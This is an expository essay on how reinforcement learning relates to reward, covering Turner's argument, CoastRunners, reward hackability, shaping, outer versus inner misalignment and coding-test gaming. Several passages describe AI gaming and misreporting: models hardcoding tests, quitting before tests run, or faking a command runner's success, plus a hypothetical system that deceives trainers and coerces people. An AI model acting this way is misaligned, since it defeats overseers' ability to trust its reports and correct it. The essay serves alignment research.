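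Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a policy gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favors reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for spreading genes but produced people who care about many other things.

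This is a good answer to the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it is weaker as a prediction, because what earns reward often differs from what completes the task. In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better in training if it chooses actions it expects to earn reward than if it tries to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to select such policies over time. His argument doesn't apply to CoastRunners, where hitting targets always earns points. But when human raters make mistakes, a system could earn more reward by learning what those mistakes are.

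Turner answers in part that a policy learns only from what it tries. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy usually assume that the learner explores everything, and he notes that a real learner under such a guarantee would have to travel across the world to try cocaine if the reward were high enough. The same effect appears in the formula for the average step, which contains the factor $p(1-p)$. If the boat almost never circles, this factor is close to zero, and a much higher reward in the lagoon makes little difference.

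Turner also limits the claim. In a note from September 2023, he says that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which learn without predicting the consequences of actions. These include REINFORCE and a widely used relative, PPO. He thought the choice of algorithm might affect what a system comes to value, but not his point that reward doesn't express the goodness of outcomes. He accepted that capable systems would probably have weaker, secondary values around reward, as some people do. He had not analyzed systems that begin as pretrained language models. OpenAI has tested whether a model of this kind sides with its grader or an opposing authority.

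### Systems that plan and systems that learn to learn

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that many important systems do optimize reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, examines many possible continuations before each move. A neural network estimates the outcome of each position, and the search favors moves with the best estimates. At the end of a game, it receives the true reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Such programs will give up territory when they are ahead if this makes a win more certain, because the reward doesn't depend on the margin.

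Turner replied that such a system might instead pursue whatever its network's estimates track, such as capturing pieces. Gwern answered that further search corrects errors in those estimates, because an unlimited search would reach the end of every game and use only true results. That is right for unlimited search, but a real program has only seconds per move, so whether it pursues wins or something that usually accompanies them depends on how good its estimates are and how far ahead it looks.

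"Reward" is also ambiguous here. AlphaZero searches for positions that count as wins under the rules of the game. Its model of the game includes boards and stones but not the computer memory that stores the reward, so it cannot consider a plan to alter that memory. In Turner's test, a system must choose between reward and the task, but the two never differ in any position in AlphaZero's model. Gwern is right that the program plans for high reward, but that doesn't mean it would tamper with its reward if it could.

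A boat that chose its route by predicting points would adapt without retraining, as would a feed that plans. If an engineer changed the scoring rule inside the boat's planner so that the targets in the lagoon were worth nothing, the boat would leave immediately. Turner's note excludes such planners.

Gwern's other objection applies even within the limits of that note, because a model-free algorithm can train a network to pursue reward. Suppose there are two slot machines, and only the left one pays well. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs until it always picks the left machine. If the network's parameters are then frozen and the machines are swapped, it keeps picking the left one. Suppose REINFORCE instead trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, on the history of its choices and payouts, and the machines are swapped from time to time during training. This network can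 learn to switch machines after a few losses, even with its parameters frozen.

How many losses it should tolerate depends on the machines. Suppose the good machine pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, with a 1% chance that they swap after each round. By Bayes' rule, each loss divides the odds that the current machine is the good one by four. Allowing for possible swaps, those odds are about 75 to 1 after a long winning run, 16 to 1 after one loss, and 4 to 1 after two. After three losses in a row they are slightly below even, so a perfect player switches. A network that approximated this rule would be using reward as evidence about where to find more reward.

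The recurrent network can do this because its inputs include past rewards, unlike in the boat example. It would also follow false payouts if someone typed them in. Both the simple network and the recurrent one are trained with the same algorithm and the same reward for each choice, but only the recurrent network's behavior tracks reward when conditions change. So Turner's statement that deep reinforcement learning "will not" produce systems that primarily value reward is too strong, even for policy gradients. The derivation supports the weaker claim that it need not produce such systems.

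### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Even if the boat doesn't pursue points, training increases them. Williams proved that REINFORCE changes the parameters along the gradient of expected reward. Engineers also raise the score when they compare algorithms, adjust learning rates and discard runs that score badly. OpenAI put CoastRunners in a benchmark, so its researchers were using the score to judge their algorithms. A high score from a circling boat would have counted as evidence that an algorithm was good at racing games, even though its boat had never finished a race.

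Richard Ngo, commenting on Turner's essay, suggested distinguishing the reinforcement learning algorithm's optimization target from the policy's. He disliked Turner's title because it implies there is only one target. The distinction resolves much of the argument, because reward is the algorithm's target by construction, but whether it is also the policy's target depends on the inputs, the tasks and what the network has learned.

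Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. Many scientists use reinforcement learning to model human motivation, which requires something in us that corresponds to reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) writes that reward has to both provide simple signals from which the brain can learn and be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve.

Inborn signals, such as those from eating rich food, guide learning well. But if they were also our ultimate aim, science and love would only be ways of getting more of these signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. Alternatively, reward could be the satisfaction of goals we acquire, such as proving a theorem or raising happy children. Then we have to explain how people learn those goals without an earlier aim to guide them.

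De Font-Reaulx himself argues that reward signals are evidence about another quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and increase. He compares them to signals from the retina, which we use as evidence of how far away an object is. A person who understands this has no reason to press the button, because its signal would be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

This account supports part of Turner's position, because it allows an agent to learn from reward without aiming at it. But de Font-Reaulx gives the mind one fixed target, whereas Turner expects training to build up a variety of values. The boat also has no obvious counterpart to basic value. The account fits the view of OpenAI's researchers better, since they treated points as evidence of good racing. De Font-Reaulx shows that an agent can still learn the right values from a noisy signal if the signal is correct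 on average, but not if it is systematically misleading, as sweetness is for someone who wants to eat healthily. Points in the lagoon were misleading in this way, so more practice would not have corrected the error.

### A mismatch without a motive

We can identify what was misaligned in CoastRunners without deciding what the boat's goals were. In the made-up version of the game, circling scores 36 and racing scores 30. If the designers value a finished race at 1 and an unfinished one at 0, the highest-scoring policy (circling) is worth 0 and the best available policy (racing) is worth 1, so the gap is 1. The result would be the same if the winning policy were a recorded sequence of button presses.

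Hubinger's informal test from 2020 also classifies the boat correctly. The test is whether we would like a model that was trying to optimize the reward, and we would not like a boat that was trying to maximize points, because it would circle. The test is hypothetical, so it applies whether or not the real boat has any such aim. The case also differs from Hubinger's mazes, in which a policy learned to follow green arrows although the reward was for reaching the exit. OpenAI's boat was still playing the game it had trained on, and circling earned more reward than racing.

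The mismatch explains why training favored circling, but several policies could have produced the same circles. One might steer towards any target it sees, another might head for that particular lagoon, and a third might repeat a timed series of turns. On a new track without a lagoon, the first might follow the targets to the finish line while the others failed in different ways. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) makes the same point about much more capable systems. Systems that do equally well in training could pursue reward for its own sake, seek power and score well in order to gain it, or have a patchwork of narrower drives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen's post, adds that very similar behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes later.

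The motive also affects which fixes would work. Retraining the boat with a reward for finishing should work for any of the three policies. But a capable system that valued the reward signal itself might instead try to change the recorded score, and a better scoring rule would not remove that incentive.

Such cases are usually called "reward hacking", a term that can obscure this difference. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) separates exploiting a misspecified reward, in which training reinforces unwanted behavior that scores well, from gaming a task, in which a model cheats on instructions it has received. The boat is an example only of the first, because nobody had given it instructions.

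### When a proxy can mislead

The boat's reward was a proxy for finishing the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could lead training astray, and their answer likewise makes no mention of what a policy wants. Let $J_1$ be the expected true reward and $J_2$ the expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

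$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In CoastRunners, $\pi'$ is racing and $\pi$ is circling. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can't reduce the true reward.

Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rewarding every room equally can also fail. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3). If the kitchen were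 worth 2, the same proxy would be unhackable.

The set of available policies matters as much as the rewards. Suppose we return to the proxy that ignores the kitchen, but the robot can also act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic with probability 0.4, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.4 on both measures. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy, although neither reward has changed.

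This is an instance of a general theorem. If a set of policies includes all small variations on some randomized policy, then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them is indifferent between all the policies. Restricting the set to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help. The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum,

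$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits usually counting for less. Small changes to the policy can move these counts in any feasible direction. If the two rewards rank policies differently at all, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The boat with two policies shows why the condition is necessary. If the true reward ranks racing above circling, a proxy can give the same ranking, reverse it, or score the two equally. Reversing the ranking makes the pair hackable, and equal scores give no signal for choosing between them.

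Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a very strict standard. It counts a disagreement about any two policies, even if training would never find them, whereas the gap depends only on the policy with the highest score. In one of their examples, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if the proxy undervalues that.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one in use before training, but the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If human players are the reference for CoastRunners, and their points correlate with finishing well, the score is hackable by this definition too.

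In practice, a hackable proxy often does no harm. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized proxies with increasing strength in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often proxies written by engineers fail. But it shows that a proxy can rank some policies wrongly without leading training to a worse result.

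Skalse and colleagues concluded that rewards learned from data are best seen as "auxiliaries to policy learning, rather than specifications that should be optimized", and that people should validate the resulting policy before using it. They based this on comparing rankings of policies, while Turner came to a similar view of reward by considering how updates change a network.

### A different reward with the same best policy

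A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does can still look quite different from it. Designers often add small rewards along the way to a goal, a practice called reward shaping, because a system may otherwise take a very long time to reach the goal by chance. DeepMind (2020) warned that such additions can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", and gave CoastRunners as an example.

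A potential is a number $\Phi(s)$ for each situation $s$, such as 10 for every checkpoint the boat has passed. When the boat moves from $s$ to $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the additions almost entirely cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

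If the potential is zero whenever a run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the boat started, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking the same.

Suppose finishing is worth 100 and the course has five checkpoints. One boat finishes. Another circles, crossing the first checkpoint line 20 times, ten in each direction, and never finishes. With $\gamma = 1$, their totals are as follows.

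| Reward | Boat that finishes | Boat that circles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for finishing | 100 | 0 |
| The same, plus 10 for each crossing of a checkpoint line | 150 | 200 |
| The same, plus potential-based shaping | 100 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, circling earns more reward than finishing. Potential-based shaping gives the boat 10 points for crossing the line forwards and subtracts 10 when it returns, so circling earns no net shaping reward. A boat that finishes also loses its 50 points of shaping reward at the end, when the potential returns to zero.

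Turner mentions shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards represent what designers ultimately want. He is right about individual rewards, since giving 10 points for a checkpoint doesn't mean that anyone values checkpoints. But the total rewards still rank policies exactly as the designers would. A reward can therefore be a good training objective without describing how valuable each outcome is, and the gap depends only on whether it is a good training objective.

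DeepMind describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which suggests that they supplemented a reward for finishing the race. But according to OpenAI, the score came from hitting targets and did not directly reward progress around the course. Making those points potential-based would have stopped the boat from gaining by circling, but it would not have taught the boat to race, because without a separate reward for finishing, every policy would have received the same total.

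## A code-writing system and rewards that were never given

In CoastRunners, circling earned points throughout training, so the score is easy to blame. The cause of a failure is less clear if every reward in training went to good work and the system did something terrible only afterwards. In January 2023 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah published a thought experiment about such a system, as part of an argument against sorting failures into outer and inner ones.

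### One story, two versions

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The system discusses with people what they need and writes the code, and human programmers check whether it is useful. If it is, they merge it into the program and the system gets a reward. The programmers never make a mistake during training. After release, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

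Shah's second version adds what the system was thinking. It noticed that it was in training, and it wrote useful code to trick people into believing it was helpful. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah gave both versions to more than ten full-time alignment researchers and asked whether each was outer or inner misalignment. A majority called the first outer, and almost everyone called the second inner. But the second version only adds information to the first, so anyone who is sure the second is inner should find the first at least ambiguous.

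New information can reasonably change a guess. Suppose a researcher is certain that the second version is inner and thinks there is a 40% chance that something like it explains the first. The chance that the first is outer is then at most 60%. To be 90% confident that it is outer, she would have to put the chance of hidden deception at 10% or less. One reader of Shah's essay reasoned roughly this way, but Shah doubts that this reasoning explains the answers in general, because he expects most researchers to find deception fairly likely.

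Shah suspects instead that people say "outer" when a description is about the training process and "inner" when it is about the system's thoughts. This explanation fits the answers, but the distinction doesn't work for classifying failures, because most failures of this kind involve both a training process that went wrong and a system whose thinking leads to harm. The poll was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is better evidence about first impressions than about considered views.

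Almost anyone would call a system that builds farms to get its code merged an agent, so the confusion here doesn't come from doubt about agency, unlike the confusion over the hospital's risk score.

### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

One way to make the terms more precise is to compare three objectives. The ideal objective describes the behavior the designers want, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes what the system ends up doing. Outer misalignment is then a mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives.

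To apply this to the code-writing system, we need to know its design objective. Two candidates fit everything that happened in training:

| Situation | Did it occur in training? | Reward for code a programmer judges useful | Reward for code a programmer merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful code, programmer free to refuse | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Useless code, programmer free to refuse | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Useless code, programmer under threat | No | 0 | 1 |

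If the design objective is the programmer's judgment of usefulness, the farms earn no reward. The failure is then inner, because the objective was fine and the system departed from it. If the design objective is the merge itself, every forced merge earns a reward, so the failure is outer.

What the programmers would have rewarded depends on the situation in which we imagine asking them. A programmer who reads a description of the farms today will say that the useless code deserves no reward, but she would press the merge button if she were a prisoner on a farm. Shah argues that we have to choose one of these hypothetical situations before the comparison gives any answer.

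Turner describes a similar case in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. He imagines watching an AI through one-way glass and pressing a reward button whenever it solves a maze and touches a gold coin. The AI could fool him by replacing the window with a convincing display. Turner reports that Hubinger privately used a definition in which the target is a model whose goal is the one the reward function describes. Here that goal is getting gold coins, even though a fake coin on a display would also make Turner press the button.

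By the same reasoning, the reward for pull requests describes useful code, and the farms are an inner failure. Most engineers would probably describe their own reward this way. But this description relies on what the designers intended, which makes the design objective hard to tell apart from the ideal one. If we always interpret rewards this way, we will hardly ever find a mismatch between the two objectives.

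The gap between training score and value worked well as a measure for the cow detectors, but it has the same difficulty here. Suppose an honest system would get 20 merges a day after release and the farm-builder would get 10,000. If the score $J$ is the average reward in training, the two systems tie, because both wrote equally useful code. The gap is then large if every top-scoring system has to be good, and zero if one good system is enough. If $J$ also covers the period after release and counts forced merges, the farm-builder scores far higher and there is a gap under either requirement. If $J$ covers that period but does not count forced merges, the honest system scores higher and there is no gap.

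### Was the feedback on the training data bad?

A second test avoids these hypothetical situations by using only the feedback actually given in training. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if it was good but the system behaved badly in new situations.

This is closer to what an engineer needs to know. The fix for bad feedback is a better feedback process, while the fix for poor generalization is more varied training data or a different architecture. If the feedback would have been wrong only in situations that never came up in training, correcting it would not change the trained system.

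Some hypothetical questions remain, because the system could have acted differently in the situations it did face. For example, would the programmers have rewarded the system if it had left out a requested feature to avoid creating a security hole? The programmers can probably answer such questions, because they concern ordinary code reviews.

Deciding what counts as good feedback is harder. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, the programmers gave it perfectly, and the failure is inner in both versions of the story. If good feedback must reward good outputs only when the system chose them for the right reasons, the failure in the second version is outer, because the programmers rewarded useful code that the system wrote to deceive them. The first version becomes ambiguous, because it leaves out the system's reasons.

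The stricter standard therefore reverses the answer that almost every researcher gave for the second version, although the facts are the same. A company that wants its overseers to catch deception has good reason to adopt this standard, even if it may seem unfair to the programmers, who couldn't tell what the system was thinking. If the company counts their oversight as a failure, it has a reason to give them better tools.

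Real feedback also contains mistakes, and the test doesn't specify how many are too many. Suppose the programmers merged 10,000 pull requests in training, including three useless ones that a tired reviewer accepted only because the system kept pestering her. Those three merges might not matter, or the system might have learned from them to pressure people.

### Finding the main cause

To separate these possibilities, we need to know what the three merges did. Ngo's test of whether incorrect rewards were the main cause of a failure can help. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, he proposes making the test more exact by measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the bad behavior. Methods that trace a model's outputs to particular training examples might help measure this. The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected examples had a large effect, and clearly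 inner if even large changes to the rewards would hardly have helped.

If withholding the reward for the three useless merges would have prevented the farms, the farms count as an outer failure under this test, no matter how small a share of the data those merges were. Shah's original story has no such merges, so the failure there looks inner. The programmers could only have withheld rewards for useful code, which would have taught the system to write worse code.

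Ngo also argues that this situation might be common in very capable systems, because a system with bad goals could plausibly earn as much reward in training as one with good goals by acting deceptively, as in Shah's second version. Rewards that depend only on behavior can't distinguish between the two systems, so something else has to determine which one training produces.

But whether a failure counts as inner or outer partly depends on which rewards designers are able to give, so an inner failure could be relabeled as outer when new tools become available. Some researchers have proposed rewards that depend on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. If these worked, the programmers could have penalized deceptive thoughts, and the same farms would count as an outer failure. Ngo accepts this and considers it an advantage, because it turns an obscure problem into one that people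 know how to fix.

Shah thinks looking for the main cause improves on the other two tests but is hard to make precise, because many failures have no single root cause. Suppose the farms appear only if the system both got the three bad merges and has an architecture that generalizes easily from pestering people to coercing them. Either correcting the merges or changing the architecture would prevent all the harm, so by this measure each is 100% responsible and neither is the main cause. The hospital's risk score was an easier case, because changing the label alone removed most of the problem.

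### Can a reward matter if nobody gave it?

A reader of Shah's essay had a more basic objection to the first test. Even if we knew exactly what reward the programmers would have given on the farms, that reward couldn't explain why the system went wrong, because they never gave it during training and so it can't have influenced the trained system.

The update rule for REINFORCE, which the boat example used, makes this objection exact. If $r_t$ is the reward for action $a_t$ at step $t$, the parameters after $T$ steps are

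$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\,\nabla\ln\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

The sum includes only rewards that the system received. Suppose the company trains the system twice, with the same starting parameters and random choices. In the first run, the company's documents give "useful code" as the rule for giving rewards, and in the second they give "merged code". No programmer is under threat in either run, so the rewards are the same and the two networks end up with identical parameters. Yet under the first test, one network's farms would count as an inner failure and the other's as an outer failure.

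This objection is strong against using the design objective to explain a particular failure, but much weaker against judging a reward rule in advance. "Reward whatever gets merged" is a dangerous rule even if nobody has yet been threatened, because further training might produce a threat and then reward it. The 2020 definition of outer alignment, which assumes perfect training and unlimited data, is easier to defend as a warning of this kind than as an explanation of a past failure.

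The rewards could also actually be given if the system keeps learning after its release, as Ngo expects very capable systems to do. Each forced merge would then earn a reward and strengthen the behavior. Ngo suggests asking whether better rewards after release could have changed such a system's goals quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe. That seems unlikely here, since the system is holding captive the people who are supposed to withhold the reward. Shah would instead pick the moment when the system begins to carry out its plan and treat everything before it as training. The forced merges happen after that moment, so they would not count as bad training feedback.

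### Two models with the same outputs

The 2020 definition faces another objection, which applies even if training covers every possible situation. Take any model $M$ that does as well as possible on a loss function. Now imagine a second model, $M'$, that is identical except that it hacks the computer's operating system each time it starts up. It then gives exactly the same outputs as $M$. If the loss $\ell$ depends only on the input $x$ and the model's output, then

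$$M'(x)=M(x)\ \text{for all } x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad E[\ell(M'(x),x)]=E[\ell(M(x),x)]$$

So $M'$ is also optimal, but nobody would call it aligned. Since the definition requires *every* optimal model to be aligned, no loss function of this kind can be outer aligned, whether it is for detecting cows or writing code. The only exceptions are losses that no model optimizes perfectly, which meet the requirement trivially.

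More data can't solve this problem, because $M$ and $M'$ give the same output in every situation. Only a loss that depends on something besides outputs could distinguish them. If the hacking takes extra computation, for example, a small penalty for computation would favor $M$. More data could help with the farm-builder, which behaves differently from an honest system as soon as it has a chance to coerce someone, so a training situation that offered this chance could distinguish the two.

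The argument also assumes that $M'$ is among the systems training could produce. This is reasonable if training searches over arbitrary computer programs, but less so if the model is a cow detector that performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions, which ordinarily can't attack the operating system. Hubinger has accepted that a loss function is aligned only relative to some class of models, and the cow detector shows why that matters. Even where $M'$ is possible, training doesn't particularly favor hacking if hacking doesn't change the loss. The objection mostly shows that requiring every optimal model to be good is too strict, as the tic-tac-toe example also suggested.

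Turner reaches a similarly sweeping conclusion from the fact that any reward is a number that a physical device produces. Even if the device gives high numbers only when things are going well, an agent that can alter it can make the numbers higher still. Penalizing the agent for tampering may not help. If the penalty is 1,000 points a day for the ten days it takes to break in, and the altered device then gives a million points a day, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will still tamper.

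Unlike the argument about $M'$, this one applies only to a system that looks for ways to get the highest number, and Turner doubts that training usually produces such systems. Ngo puts tampering in a third category because neither "outer" nor "inner" seems to fit it.

### CoinRun

The tests give much more consistent results for CoinRun, a platform game in which a player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the policy still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ran to the right-hand end of the level and ignored the coin.

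This is a real counterpart to Hubinger's imaginary mazes with green arrows and the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on correct rewards competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The policy may only have a habit of moving right and jumping over things, since "goal" need not refer to anything inside the network. Its behavior counts as competent because it would score well if the aim were to reach the end of the level, a sensible aim for this kind of game.

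CoinRun is an inner failure by both tests. It is one by the first test because the design objective is code, so anyone can run it on the new levels and see that reaching the end without the coin earns nothing. What the reward would have been is not in dispute, unlike in the case of the programmers. It is one by the second test because all the feedback in training was correct.

The third test gives the same answer because heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end produce the same actions in the training levels. No reward for those actions could have favored one habit over the other. The researchers could change the levels, though, and placing the coin at random in even a small share of them made the mistake much less common.

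But the levels are part of the training setup, and Hubinger classed the environment as outer in a 2020 reply to a reader. If that includes the choice of training levels, CoinRun is an outer failure. So is almost any failure in an unfamiliar situation, since designers could nearly always have prevented it by including that situation in training. Very few failures would then count as inner misalignment. Most people avoid this by calling CoinRun inner, which is sensible, but it means that "inner" sometimes refers to a fault that is easiest to fix by changing the training data.

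### What to call it

Steven Byrnes defends the two terms with a simpler criterion, which he applies to rewards that depend only on a system's outward behavior. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to try to do one thing and it ends up trying to do another. Byrnes calls the failure outer if the AI was rewarded in training for doing the wrong thing or punished for doing the right thing. He calls it inner if the AI was rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons or punished for doing the wrong thing for the right reasons.

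Byrnes restated the first half in *Reward Function Design* (2025), where outer misalignment includes rewarding behavior that is "immediately contrary to what the programmer was going for". The boat's circling meets this condition. Neither version of the pull-request story meets it, because training never rewarded useless code, so both are cases of inner misalignment.

This criterion depends only on rewards that the system actually received, so it avoids the problem of rewards that were never given. It also helps a designer decide when to stop adjusting the reward. Byrnes argues that if wrong behavior is hardly ever rewarded, switching to a different behavior-based reward can only make things worse, and the designer should look for improvements elsewhere, for instance in the training environment.

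The criterion's main limitation is that Byrnes developed it for systems in which one part learns to estimate how good a plan is and another part uses those estimates to choose. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, defines inner alignment to mean that these estimates accurately reflect the rewards a plan would bring. Byrnes acknowledges that most people use the terms inner and outer alignment for other kinds of training. The criterion would also need revising for rewards that depend on a system's thoughts, because such rewards could punish doing "the right thing for the wrong reasons".

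Turner doesn't seem to have answered Byrnes directly, but he has answered an imaginary defender who wants to keep the term "outer alignment" by giving it a more reasonable meaning. He advises people to "allocate different phrases to different concepts", so someone who means that wrong behavior got rewarded should just say that. Turner agrees that rewarding good behavior usually helps. But he worries that people defend this modest claim when challenged, then go back to the much more ambitious aim of a reward that expresses everything people want and that no system could exploit, even in situations far outside human experience.

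Byrnes agrees with the title of Turner's essay and doesn't think that outer and inner alignment need separate solutions. He has also noticed that his two terms mean more or less the same as "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization", and has considered dropping them, though he finds "outer" and "inner" a better mental picture. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether that picture is worth the confusion.

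Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) makes a broader case for plain descriptions, warning that words such as "reward", "objective" and "agent" bring in unargued assumptions. One commenter replied that it is better to criticize bad arguments than vocabulary, since many people use these words correctly. That is fair, but Shah's poll suggests that "outer" and "inner" confuse even specialists. Plain descriptions expose the choice that the poll's answers left unclear. In Shah's story, the programmers did not reward useless code during training, although they would have merged it under threat.

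Shah proposes that people stop using "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" to classify failures and, at most, use them for the parts of a plan. A designer would first decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations in which the system behaves badly and correct that behavior. The second step roughly corresponds to outer alignment and the third to inner alignment. Paul Christiano takes a similar view in an interview that Turner quotes. He doesn't think one can look at a system and separate its outer alignment from its inner alignment, and he mostly uses the terms for a two-step strategy of finding a good objective and then building a system that adopts it.

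This approach has the advantage of making the designers choose a standard before anything goes wrong. If they decide that good feedback must reward only code written for the right reasons, checking the system for deception becomes part of the second step, although many people would call that checking inner alignment. Even for plans, Shah would rather talk about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data, and what the system knows that its overseers don't.

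People will still need to explain failures, including ones nobody planned for. But an engineer investigating the farms would learn less from either label than from being told that the programmers rewarded only useful code and that no training task gave the system an opportunity to threaten them.

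## Language models trained to pass coding tests

In Shah's story, programmers read each piece of code before the system got its reward. Companies that train language models to program often use automatic tests instead. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The model reads a problem, writes a program and gets a reward if the program passes the tests.

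Suppose the problem is to add up the digits of a number, and the tests expect 3 for 12 and 9 for 405. The model could write a program that adds the digits, or it could hardcode the answers by returning 3 for 12, 9 for 405 and 0 for everything else. Both programs pass and earn the full reward, but the second returns 0 for 77, whose digits add up to 14.

If a test is wrong, a program that hardcodes the expected output scores higher than a correct one. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025), one problem is to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expects 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails, while a hardcoded one returns 20 and passes. If the tests are correct, both programs pass. Whether the setup is still outer misaligned then depends, as with the cow detectors, on whether outer alignment requires every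 top-scoring program to be good or at least one.

Models can also pass coding tests with tricks less crude than hardcoding. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models in an environment where a program could pass by quitting before any test ran. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a recent language model, describes models that were asked to fix a bug in existing software and instead downloaded a later version that already contained the fix. One model that Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained for *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* replaced the program that runs commands on the computer with a dummy that always reported success.

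People call all of this "reward hacking". Turner points out that since 2016 the term has covered two things. One, which he calls specification gaming, is finding an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hardcoding. The other, which he calls reward optimization, is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. We can tell from a hardcoded program that the model gamed the specification, but we can't tell why it did so.

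### Training only on honest answers

Azarbal and colleagues tested whether perfect grading prevents specification gaming, as it would if faulty rewards were the only cause. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and problems that each came with one wrong test. They first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to "special-case" its program by adding a rule just for one test's input, which it did in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the results partly by hand. This left 146 examples without any special-casing.

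They trained the model to reproduce these answers, including the reasoning it had written before each one, but deleted the instruction to pass the tests by any means. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased more often than before training. When they trained on the same answers and left the instruction in, it special-cased less often.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning in the examples. Half of the 146 examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model planned to return the first of three numbers to satisfy an incorrect test, then wrote a program that correctly returned the largest. Because the instruction had been deleted, the model learned to reason this way in response to an ordinary request.

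A made-up example shows how honest answers can have this effect. Let $c$ be the chance that the model thinks about how to satisfy the tests, and $h$ the chance that it then special-cases. If it special-cases only after such thoughts, its overall rate of special-casing is $ch$. Suppose training on the honest answers moves $c$ to 0.5, because half of the examples contain such thoughts, and lowers $h$ from 0.4 to 0.2.

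| Model | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely thinks about the tests (c = 0.1) | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| Usually thinks about the tests (c = 0.9) | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |

The results for other OpenAI models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the instruction deleted made GPT-4o special-case more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, special-case less. Every model special-cased more when the instruction was deleted than when it was left in.

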